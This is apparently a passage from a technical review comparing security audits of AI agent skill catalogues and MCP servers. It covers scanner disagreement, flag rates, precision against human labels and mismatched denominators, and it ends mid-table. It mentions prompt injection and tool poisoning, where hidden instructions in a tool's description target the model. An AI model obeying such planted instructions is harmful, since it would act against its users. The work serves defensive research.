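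Holzbauer and colleagues also do not report how many known malicious skills the check would catch. Their two reviewers judged all 18 repositories in their sample harmless. But if only 0.52% of the pairs are suspicious, a random 18 would contain none about 91% of the time, so a method that cleared every skill would probably have passed this test too.

Even a perfect version of the check would cover less than most audits do, because it detects only malice. For example, the exploitable version of the invented backup skill lets anyone who shares a folder with the user redirect the notes. The check would still clear this skill if its README describes a backup tool and its code makes backups, because the skill would fit its repository.

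## Why scanners disagree about the same components

When several scanners inspect the same components, any disagreement comes from the scanners themselves or from how auditors count their results, because the catalogue, sample and date are the same.

### Five scanners on 27,111 skills

*Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), another version of *Context Matters*, compares five scanners on 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five had inspected. Three, Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket, supply the results Skills.sh shows users. The fourth is Cisco's Skill Scanner, and the fifth is the researchers' own analysis, in which GPT-5.3 answered 25 questions about each skill.

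At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of these had a flag from only one. The flag rate depends on how many scanners have to agree:

| Rule for counting a skill as flagged | Skills | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scanner | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least two | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least three | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least four | 201 | 0.7% |
| All five | 33 | 0.12% |

For the same skills and scans, the first rule gives a rate about 250 times as high as the last. Adding a scanner can only raise the any-scanner rate and lower the unanimous one, so neither means much unless the auditors say how many scanners they used. The 19.29% reported earlier for Skills.sh also follows the any-scanner rule, but it seems to cover only the catalogue's own three scanners, because the GPT-5.3 analysis alone flagged 14,343 Skills.sh skills, more than the 12,004 counted in that figure.

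Counting flagged repositories instead of flagged skills raises the 19.29% to 45.9%.

The scanners agree more often than chance would predict. They produced 11,747 flags, an average of about 2,350 each. If five unrelated scanners each flagged that many skills, we would expect all five to agree on less than one skill and at least three to agree on about 155. In fact, all five agreed on 33 skills, and at least three agreed on 741.

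The percentage overlap between two scanners depends on which scanner's total is the denominator. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged. Both percentages are based on the same shared skills, so the GPT-5.3 analysis must have flagged about 3.2 times as many skills as Cisco's scanner (33 ÷ 10.2). The gap between the percentages reflects that difference in totals and doesn't show which scanner is more accurate.

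### Three scanners and a registry verdict

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on a much larger collection, the latest versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it mainly inspects | Skills flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
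| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and lists of suspicious web addresses | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 | 48.7% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, at least two flagged 9.6%, and all three flagged 0.69%.

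Koc and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of scanners with the Jaccard index, which is the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. The index is 1 if the two scanners flag the same skills and 0 if they flag none in common. The researchers also calculated kappa, and both measures were close to zero for every pair.

However, two scanners with very different flag rates can't score highly on the Jaccard index. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the index would be only 4,434 / 32,856, or 0.13. The paper doesn't give these maximum values, but they follow from its counts:

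| Pair | Jaccard index | Highest possible | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 0.065 | 0.85 | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 0.094 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.082 |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with the roughly 49% expected if their results were unrelated. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that static analysis flagged, even though the two have similar flag rates and both examine bundled files.

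Koc and colleagues then compared the scanners with ClawHub's own verdict. An automated review called ClawScan decides whether each skill is clean, suspicious or malicious, using the scanners' results along with information about the skill's origin and moderation history:

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
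|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but few of the malicious ones, and VirusTotal did the reverse. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of risk, with VirusTotal finding malware in bundled code and SkillSpector finding excessive or poorly disclosed powers.

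The table can't confirm this, because the verdict is not independent of the scanners. ClawScan receives their results before it gives a verdict, so skills that VirusTotal flags may be more likely to be judged malicious. Nearly all the verdicts also came from a language model, GPT-5.5, which may share some of SkillSpector's tendencies. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and don't treat the verdicts as ground truth. They also count a missing scan as "not flagged", so SkillSpector may not have returned a result for some of the malicious skills it appears to have passed.

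### Comparing the scanners with human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang also found wide disagreement on ClawHub in June 2026. They compared VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model across 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills (39.0%) and all three flagged 446 (0.7%), so they disagreed on 23,702.

Xiong and Zhang needed human labels to find out which scanners were right. They began with the 276 skills whose exact files they could match to a scan. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154. They grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones by how much evidence of privileged capabilities they contained. They sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills.

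Two reviewers labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that they raised a definite concern that a person should review. This is broader than malice, but a sensitive capability was not enough by itself. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills:

| Scanner | Precision (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
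|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) |

The language model found the most skills of concern but also raised the most false alarms, while static analysis was the most cautious. Their precision intervals overlap widely, so the test doesn't show which one's flags are more reliable.

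The paper does not test the any-scanner rule, but its published rates make a test possible. They imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The reviewers would have flagged 24.2% of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37, so the three scanners together found about 70 of the 107. That is about 5 more than the language model found alone, but adding the other two scanners also raised false alarms from about 32 to about 52.

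### Different inputs, questions and thresholds

Scanners disagree partly because they inspect different parts of a skill. Only 19.7% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset include a bundled file, and only 10.1% include code. VirusTotal's antivirus engines therefore have little to check in most skills, while SkillSpector can always analyse the instructions.

Scanners also measure different things. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using a desktop program's login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's verdict was clean because the skill is open about what it does. Both results are reasonable, since the score reflects how much access the skill has and the verdict reflects whether it is a concern for ClawHub. Another skill received a malicious verdict for promoting ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It might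 not harm the person who installs it, so a scanner that looks for threats to the user could reasonably pass it.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* classifies skills by intent and harm. Skills designed to compromise the user are malicious, and those with unclear intent are suspicious. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if it could cause damage and benign if it shows no harmful behaviour. The paper applies these categories to the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. It classifies only 95 as malicious, 34 as benign, and the other 28 as risky or suspicious. Scanners will inevitably disagree about some skills if experts disagree this much about confirmed cases.

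Thresholds matter as well, because most scanners produce graded findings that someone has to turn into a pass or a fail. *Demystifying Detectors* collected about 84,000 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub, and the flag rate depends on which findings count:

| What counts as a flag | SkillSpector's flag rate |
|---|---|
| Any finding of low severity or above | 91.4% |
| Any finding of high severity or above | 50.4% |
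| A recommendation not to install | 45.8% |

Scanners also use different rules to turn findings into a pass or fail. Cisco's scanner fails a skill that has at least one high or critical finding. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard subtracts points for each finding from a score of 100, and *Demystifying Detectors* treated a score of 60 or less as a fail. Two medium findings are enough to reach that score, so if both scanners reported only the same two medium findings in a skill, AI-Infra-Guard would fail it and Cisco's scanner would pass it.

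Disagreement between scanners also depends on whether a study counts "suspicious" labels as flags. Xiong and Zhang counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" labels, and the language model had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. If they had counted only malicious labels, nearly all of the model's disagreements with the other scanners would have changed or disappeared.

Tests of Cisco's scanner show how much the choice of settings can matter. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, counted any alert as a flag, because this worked best on the skills they used to choose a threshold. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) used fixed settings on skills from sources that it had kept separate for testing. None of these tests used the scanner's optional language model:

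| Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| *Demystifying Detectors*, high or critical findings | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, fixed settings | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The tests used different skills, so the threshold can't explain the whole range. A skill that triggers more alerts isn't necessarily worse. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, rules for YARA, a general tool for matching patterns in files, produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

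### Whether disagreement shows error

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to each scanner examining a different risk, not to deficiencies in the scanners. Alternatively, the scanners may often be wrong. If all three of Xiong and Zhang's scanners were checking for the same risks, at least one would be wrong about each of the 23,702 disputed skills, and their average error rate would be at least 23,702 / (3 × 61,990), or 12.7%.

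A fairer test is to ask all the scanners one question and compare their answers with known labels. *Demystifying Detectors* did this with 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some scanners ran with a choice of language models, including Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 85.1% | 50.4% |
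| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Scanners still disagree when they test for the same thing. Some of the disagreement comes from strictness, since a stricter scanner catches more malicious skills but also flags more benign ones. But strictness can't explain why skill-vetter caught more malicious skills than skillscan-security while flagging fewer benign ones. Changing only SkillSpector's language model also changed its results on the same skills.

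*MaliciousSkillBench* gives an even clearer example of scanner error. A scanner called SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of malicious skills and 49.9% of harmless ones, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than the ones it didn't flag.

Evidence also suggests that scanners detect different things. In one of the datasets in *Demystifying Detectors*, attacks are mainly described in ordinary language. Cisco's scanner found 7.5% of the malicious skills in that dataset with rules alone and 96.8% with the language model Qwen3.6 added. Pattern rules and language models will therefore disagree most about skills whose danger lies in their instructions.

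VirusTotal's results also depend on what is being measured. On *MalSkillBench*, it found 21.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 benign ones. Against Xiong and Zhang's human labels, about half of its flags were wrong. They counted "suspicious" labels as flags, and their reviewers looked for problems that needed human review, which antivirus engines are not designed to recognise.

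The different-risks explanation is weaker for SkillSpector, which can detect malicious skills in at least some settings. It flagged only 6.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict on ClawHub, which Koc and colleagues attribute to malware being outside the part of the skill it examines. Yet in *Demystifying Detectors* it found most malicious skills with every language model tested. ClawHub's malicious skills may be of a different kind, or its copy of SkillSpector may have received less of each skill to inspect.

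Scanners disagree partly because they examine different risks and partly because they make mistakes about the risks they examine. Low overlap between their findings does not show how much each cause contributes.

### What a consensus proves

Requiring two scanners to agree removes false alarms only if the scanners make different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and that each of two scanners flags 80% of the malicious skills and 10% of the harmless ones:

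| Rule | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Both, with half of false alarms shared | 64 | 495 | 11% |

In the last row, the consensus rule misses more malicious skills than one scanner does, and nearly nine in ten of its flags are still wrong.

Real scanners do share mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors* examined false alarms from seven scanner configurations and found that access to credentials or local data was the first or second most common cause in all seven. For example, a skill that makes phone calls for the user was blocked for sending its access key to the company that issued it, which is how such services normally work. Several scanners may flag a skill like this for the same bad reason.

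The repository check in the previous section is a similar reason for caution. Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had both flagged all 2,887 cases, but only 15 still looked suspicious in context.

The unanimous and any-scanner rates also don't set limits on prevalence. True prevalence on Skills.sh could be below the unanimous rate of 0.12%, because the 33 skills that all five scanners flagged could include false alarms. It could also be above the any-scanner rate of 31.0%, because the 18,709 skills that no scanner flagged could include vulnerable ones. Among Xiong and Zhang's 276 skills, nearly a quarter of those that all three scanners passed should have been flagged.

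## Comparing rates from different audits

Most published rates come from audits that used different scanners on different catalogues. Two such rates could differ because of any step in either audit, so a reader has to compare the steps before comparing the percentages.

### Seven checks before the rates

1. Definition: do the auditors count malice, exploitable flaws, insecure practices, capabilities or a mixture?
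2. Severity cut: how serious must a finding be before the component counts?
3. Catalogue: where did the components come from, and which ones did the auditors leave out?
4. Date: when did the auditors download them?
5. Unit: is the percentage a share of skills, listings, repositories or findings, and how many did the scanner actually inspect?
6. Detector: which scanner did they use, with which language model and settings?
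7. Checking: did people examine a sample of the results, and did it include unflagged components?

A reader can sometimes use published counts to correct a mismatch, for example by dropping the low-severity tier from one audit. If that isn't possible, the reader may still be able to work out the highest and lowest values the corrected rate could take. If the definitions can't be matched at all, there is no point in comparing the rates.

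### Five audits side by side

*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes an audit by the security company Snyk. Its technical report is the source of the 76 confirmed malicious skills mentioned earlier. The team scanned 3,984 skills, made up of all of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. They found a critical issue (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 skills (13.4%). They also report that 1,467 skills (36.82%) had at least one issue "of another severity level". These lower levels cover risky features, such as reading untrusted web pages or direct access to a trading account.

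ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities* is a press release from a company that offers its own scanner for OpenClaw skills. Underhill (2026), in *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities*, gives the figure as 41.7% of about 2,890 skills, which ClawSecure took from a community list of popular skills and OpenClaw's official skills repository. The 41.7% is a vendor's claim about its own product's results, and neither text mentions a test of the scanner against human labels.

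*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) collected 40,285 listings from Skills.sh. The language model Qwen2.5-32B assigned each skill to one of four risk levels, based on the worst way someone might use it. It put 54% in the lowest level, 5% in privacy risk, 30% in moderate risk and 9% in critical risk.

The fifth audit covers MCP servers and is older. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

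| | Liu and colleagues | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawSecure | Ling and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 14 patterns, from malice to carelessness | Signs of attack, and risky features | "Substantive" vulnerabilities | Worst that the skill could do | Insecure code; tool poisoning |
| Severity cut | Any | Critical for the 13.4% | Not stated for the 41.7% | Highest of four levels | Not stated beside the rates |
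| Catalogue | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | ClawHub, top 100 of Skills.sh | Popular OpenClaw skills | Skills.sh | Anthropic's list and a GitHub search |
| Date | December 2025 | Up to 3 February 2026 | Published by February 2026 | Up to 5 February 2026 | March 2025 |
| Unit | Skill, without exact copies | Skill, by author and name | Skill | Listing, with copies | Repository |
| Number inspected | 31,132 | 3,984 | About 2,890 | 40,285 | 583, and a sample of 83 |
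| Detector | SkillScan | Snyk's agent-scan | ClawSecure's own | Qwen2.5-32B | SonarQube; mcp-scan |
| Checking | 200 skills labelled by hand | 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand | None described | None described | Manual check of how findings were grouped |
| Rate | 26.1% | 13.4%; 36.82% | 41.7% | 9% | 7.2%; 5.5% |

No two columns match in every row, but some pairs are close enough that their rates can be adjusted for comparison. The adjustment can substantially change how the rates compare.

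### Matching severity and definition

The Snyk and ClawSecure audits both covered OpenClaw skills in early 2026. Their largest figures, 36.82% and 41.7%, differ by about 5 points, but the gap is at least 9 points when only high and critical issues are counted. ClawSecure found such issues in 30.6% of skills. Snyk found critical issues in 13.4%, and its scanner has two high-severity categories, careless handling of credentials (7.1% of ClawHub skills) and hard-coded secrets (0.7%). Because some skills may have more than one of these issues, the share with at least one is at most the sum, 21.2%.

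That limit is approximate because the category rates may come from a larger scan than the 13.4% figure does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report hard-coded secrets in 34 ClawHub skills. If those are 0.7% of the total, the total is at least 4,500 ClawHub skills, more than the 3,984 in the whole audit.

The Snyk audit can also be compared with the audits of skills.rest and skillsmp.com at three levels:

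| What counts | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | ClawHub (Snyk) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 26.1% | 36.8% to 50.2% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Most severe tier | 5.2% | 13.4% | 2.6 |
| Confirmed malicious | 0.16% | 1.9% | 12 |

The first row gives a range because the phrase "another severity level" is unclear. If the 1,467 skills include all those with a critical issue, 36.8% of skills have some issue. If they include no skills with a critical issue, the share is 36.8% + 13.4% = 50.2%. The 0.16% comes from a later, larger collection by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

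The gap grows as the definition narrows, which suggests that ClawHub actually held more malware in early February 2026. It accepted direct uploads, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identified one party that had generated more than 40 similar malicious skills. However, both counts of confirmed malware are minimums, and nobody knows what share of the malicious skills each team found.

Malware explains little of the difference in the middle row. Without the 76 confirmed malicious skills, 458 of the remaining 3,908 (11.7%) would still have a critical issue. Snyk's scanner reported suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, while Liu and colleagues found supply-chain patterns of any kind in only 7.4% of theirs. The two scanners may use different criteria for suspicious downloads.

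By the summer of 2026, ClawHub no longer looked worse. In the samples that Pandey and colleagues scanned in July and August, signs of a threat were rarer on ClawHub than on skillsmp.com. ClawHub may have removed malware in the meantime, or the way the researchers selected skills may have reversed the ranking. Either way, a rate from February is weak evidence about the catalogue a user sees in August.

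Matching the definition brings another pair of audits closer together. The 9% from Ling and colleagues measures what skills are able to do, so the natural comparison is with Pandey and colleagues' exposure levels, which also ignore intent:

| | Ling and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9% | 11.9% |
| Moderate (or medium) and above | 39% | 42.0% |

The 9% and 11.9% rates are far closer to each other than to the 26.1% of skills with any of Liu and colleagues' patterns. The agreement could still be partly coincidence, because the two teams used different catalogues, models and scales.

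### How two MCP audits reached 7.2% and 86%

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers and excluded the 1,316 whose repositories had fewer than ten stars. They scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a general code scanner, so their 7.2% vulnerability rate represents about 42 servers. Exposed credentials, which affected 3.6% of servers, account for half of that rate.

The 5.5% tool-poisoning rate comes from a much smaller group, a random sample of 83 servers, because using mcp-scan meant installing each server and obtaining any passwords it needed. No whole number of servers out of 83 gives 5.5%, since four would be 4.8% and five would be 6.0%. Four out of 73 would give it, so perhaps ten servers could not complete the scan. In that case, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 13%.

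Kumar and colleagues found at least one weakness in 86.0% of 222 MCP repositories, about twelve times the other audit's 7.2%. Both teams analysed source code from GitHub and counted repositories. They used different popularity thresholds (at least ten stars versus more than 100) and dates (March 2025 versus January 2026), and Kumar and colleagues included only Python projects.

These differences seem too small to produce such a gap. The definition of a vulnerability and the detector are more likely explanations, because Kumar and colleagues used dozens of purpose-written queries and counted missing login and permission checks. Padilla's 91.8% for live servers also depends on a login check. Kumar and colleagues do not try to reconcile their rate with the earlier one, and write that, to their knowledge, no study had systematically assessed the security risks of public open-source MCP servers.

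Similar rates need the same care as different ones. Four audits report a figure between 5% and 6%:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | Skills with a high-severity pattern (Liu and colleagues) |
| 5.3% | Live MCP servers with signs of prompt injection (Padilla) |
| 5.4% | Skills with a threat verdict (Pandey and colleagues) |
| 5.5% | MCP servers with tool poisoning (Hasan and colleagues) |

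Pandey and colleagues point out that their 5.4% is close to the 5.2% and call this weak evidence for both. It may be even weaker than they suggest, because the 5.2% includes scripts that only read a credential, and the 5.4% averages two catalogues with quite different rates.

### Labels that change when others repeat a figure

People often cite a rate without its definition. The clearest case is the Snyk audit's count of 1,467 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues cite a Snyk article whose title gives "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report 1,467 as the number of skills with an issue at a severity level other than critical. That is 36.82% of 3,984 skills, so both numbers in the title probably come from the same count. The audit confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about one nineteenth of 1,467, and its scanner found prompt injection in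 only 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues describe the 36.82% more carefully, as skills with more minor pitfalls. But they say that the Snyk audit, Liu and colleagues' study (26.1%) and Ling and colleagues' study (9%) "come to a similar share of malicious skills". None of the three headline rates is a share of malicious skills. They also say that 9% of the skills in Ling and colleagues' study had critical flaws. Running arbitrary commands is one of the abilities that define the critical level, so a skill that correctly runs whatever command the user requests would be counted in that 9% even if it had no flaw.

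Denominators can also change when a rate is repeated. In their abstract, Hasan and colleagues say they evaluated 1,899 servers and then give the 7.2% rate, without mentioning the 583 servers it is based on. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a later study of MCP servers, repeats the rate as a result for all 1,899. Multiplying the two numbers gives 137 vulnerable servers instead of 42. Liu and colleagues cite both percentages with no denominator and suggest that skills may carry similar risks.

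Audits can also mean different things by "dependency". Snyk's scanner found "unverifiable dependencies" in 2.9% of ClawHub skills, while Pandey and colleagues found unpinned dependencies in 2,830 of their 6,309 skills, or 44.9%. Snyk's category covers outside content that can control what a skill does when it runs, whereas Pandey and colleagues' category includes any ordinary package without a fixed version.

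### Findings counted as skills

Near the top, ClawSecure's release gives 30.6% as the share of the 9,515 findings that have high or critical severity. In the next paragraph, it gives 30.6% as the share of skills that contain such a finding. These are different quantities, because one skill can have many findings.

Underhill's counts show that the 30.6% is a share of skills, not of findings. He reports 883 skills with at least one high or critical vulnerability, which is 30.6% of the 2,890 skills. He also reports 1,587 critical and 1,205 high-severity findings, a total of 2,792, or 29.3% of the 9,515 findings. The two percentages are so close that the mistake is easy to miss, but in another audit they could be far apart. If one skill had 99 serious findings and 99 other skills had one minor finding each, half of the findings would be serious but only 1% of the skills would have a serious finding.

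Dividing the 1,205 high-severity findings by the 2,890 skills gives 41.7%, the same as the headline rate. This may be a coincidence, someone may have counted findings as skills when calculating the rate, or the article may have reported the number of vulnerable skills as a number of findings.

The company's figures on changed code have a similar problem. The release mentions 661 code changes, and Underhill writes that 22.9% of tracked skills changed at least once. Since 661 is 22.9% of 2,890, both statements can be true only if no skill changed twice.

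ClawSecure also found signs of one malware campaign in 539 skills, or 18.7%. This is almost ten times the 1.9% that Snyk's team confirmed as malicious at about the same time, but ClawSecure doesn't report how many of the 539 were confirmed as malicious.

### One scanner on two catalogues

Running the same scanner on two catalogues removes several differences at once. Holzbauer and colleagues did this in March 2026 with Cisco's scanner and with their own GPT-5.3 analysis:

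| Source of the rate | ClawHub | Skills.sh | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catalogue's own scanners | 46.8% | 23.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% | 1.4 |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% | 1.2 |

ClawHub's vulnerability rate appears to be twice that of Skills.sh when measured by the catalogues' own scanners. Using the same scanner on both removes most of that difference. ClawHub's rate is still higher under both of the researchers' methods, but the size of the gap depends on the method.

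Coverage also differed. Cisco's scanner inspected almost all the ClawHub skills the team had collected. On Skills.sh, the published counts imply about 52,600 inspected skills, compared with 79,735 listed.

A shared scanner does not fully solve the problem of scanner errors. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same on both catalogues, the formula for the flag rate gives:

difference in flag rates = difference in prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

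The false alarms cancel out, but the measured difference is smaller than the real one because the scanner separates malicious from benign skills poorly. In *Demystifying Detectors*, Cisco's scanner flagged 36.1% of malicious skills and 12.0% of benign ones, so the factor in brackets is 0.241. The measured gap of 2.7 points between the catalogues would then mean that their shares of malicious skills differ by 11 points, with about 20% of ClawHub and 8% of Skills.sh malicious.

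Such high rates are hard to believe, given that Snyk's team confirmed a rate of 1.9% and Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% elsewhere. The scanner probably has a different false-alarm rate on each catalogue, perhaps because ClawHub has more skills with scripts.

A scanner can also give very different rates for the same catalogue at different times. In March, VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had a result. At the end of May, Koc and colleagues found that it flagged 7.7% of 67,453 skills. They counted skills with missing scans as unflagged, but counting the March data the same way still gives a rate of 26.4%. The number of flagged skills rose only from 4,421 to 5,225 while the catalogue roughly quadrupled. VirusTotal may have changed how it classifies skills, or the two teams may have converted its reports into flags differently.

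### Adjusting for scripts

Standardisation is a way to compare two groups as if they had the same mix of members. In its direct form, auditors measure the rate in every stratum of each catalogue and average those rates with the same weights for both. This requires stratum rates for both catalogues. If only one audit has published them, a reader can still work out how much the mix alone should matter, by applying that audit's rates to the other catalogue's mix. With the rates from Liu and colleagues, 40.6% for skills with scripts and 24.2% for those without, the results are:

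| Collection | Skills with scripts | Expected flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| Skills.sh | 11.8% to 15.7% | 26.1% to 26.8% |
| ClawHub | 44.1% | 31.4% |

For ClawHub, the calculation is 0.441 × 40.6% + 0.559 × 24.2% = 31.4%. A scanner like SkillScan would therefore give ClawHub a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Skills.sh, even if skills of each kind were equally risky in both catalogues. The Skills.sh figure is a range because Holzbauer and colleagues give a joint range for Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub.

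The calculation should use the actual vulnerability rate in each stratum. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that skills with scripts are "2.12×" more likely to contain vulnerabilities, but 2.12 is an odds ratio. Odds are the share of skills with vulnerabilities divided by the share without. The rates themselves are 40.6% for skills with scripts and 24.2% for skills without, a ratio of 1.68. Multiplying 24.2% by 2.12 would give 51.3% for skills with scripts and raise the expected rate for ClawHub to 36.2%, nearly 5 points too high.

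The strata also need the same definition in both catalogues. On ClawHub, 13.2% of the skills with scripts have them outside the standard "scripts" folder, compared with about 3% elsewhere. An auditor who looked only in that folder would find scripts in 38.3% of ClawHub skills and expect a vulnerability rate of 30.5%.

SkillScan's rates for skills with and without scripts may not apply to other scanners, but we can calculate how much another scanner's rates would have to differ to explain a gap between catalogues. The share of skills with scripts is 28 to 32 points higher in ClawHub than in Skills.sh. For this to explain the whole 2.7-point gap that Cisco's scanner found between them, the scanner would have to flag skills with scripts 8 to 10 points more often than skills without. SkillScan's rates differ by 16 points, so a difference of 8 to 10 points is plausible.

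In the GPT-5.3 analysis, the rates for ClawHub and Skills.sh differ by 11.5 percentage points. Scripts could explain the whole gap only if the analysis flagged skills with scripts 36 to 41 points more often than skills without them, which seems like a lot. ClawHub skills may therefore differ from Skills.sh skills in other ways that affect whether GPT-5.3 flags them.

Rates could differ between catalogues because their skills serve different purposes. Ling and colleagues rated 14% of software engineering skills on Skills.sh at the critical level, while content creation skills rarely reached it. A catalogue with more software engineering skills would therefore have a higher rate even if every skill were well made. The share of skills that are plain documentation also matters. Pandey and colleagues found that nearly half of the skills they scanned had an exposure score of zero, mostly because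 those skills contained only guidance or reference text. They suggest comparing catalogues only on skills with some exposure, which would help separate the effect of a catalogue's review policy from the effect of its contents.

### What the auditors would have to publish

Several differences remain unexplained after these adjustments. In most cases, a few more counts would settle them:

| Audit | Open question | What would answer it |
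|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Would SkillScan find a similar rate on ClawHub? | The scanner and the labelled skills, with severity broken down by scripts |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | How many skills have any issue, and how many critical ones are malicious? | The number with no findings, and the number of critical skills reviewed |
| ClawSecure | What is a "substantive" vulnerability, and is 41.7% a share of skills? | The rule for counting a skill, the number that met it, and a hand-labelled sample |
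| Ling and colleagues | How reliable are the risk levels, and how much do copies affect them? | A comparison with human labels, and rates without copies |
| Hasan and colleagues | Which servers do the two rates describe? | The number scanned by each tool, next to each percentage |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | How much of the gap between ClawHub and Skills.sh comes from scripts? | Each scanner's rate for skills with and without scripts |

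In the study by Ling and colleagues, 46.3% of listings share a name with at least one other, so copies could affect the results a lot. The 9% is too high as a rate for distinct skills if copied skills are riskier than average, and too low if they are safer. A shared name doesn't prove that two skills have the same content, so removing copies would require comparing the files.

Readers cannot tell from counts alone whether two scanners would agree on the same skill. To make that comparison possible, auditors would have to release the exact files they scanned and the verdict on each. Liu and colleagues announced an open dataset and toolkit, but Holzbauer and colleagues looked for the annotated data and couldn't find it. Pandey and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that built their scanner, keep its prompts and its verdicts on individual skills private. They acknowledge that nobody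 outside the company has evaluated the scanner and that outsiders cannot reconstruct the full results from the data they offer.

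## The chance that an agent holds at least one vulnerable component

A published rate is the chance that a single component is vulnerable, but many agents run several. The chance that at least one of them is vulnerable is higher, and how much higher depends on the number of components and whether vulnerable ones tend to occur together.

### The formula for independent installs

Suppose that a share p of the components in a catalogue are vulnerable, and that a user installs one at random. It is sound with probability 1 − p. If the user picks a second at random, without regard to the first, both are sound with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n components, the probability that all are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the agent holds at least one vulnerable component:

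chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three rates. Liu and colleagues found at least one of their 14 patterns in 26.1% of skills and a high-severity pattern in 5.2%. The third rate, 0.5%, is a round figure for confirmed malware, for which published rates range from 0.16% to 1.9%.

| Components installed | Any pattern (26.1%) | High severity (5.2%) | Confirmed malware (0.5%) |
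|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
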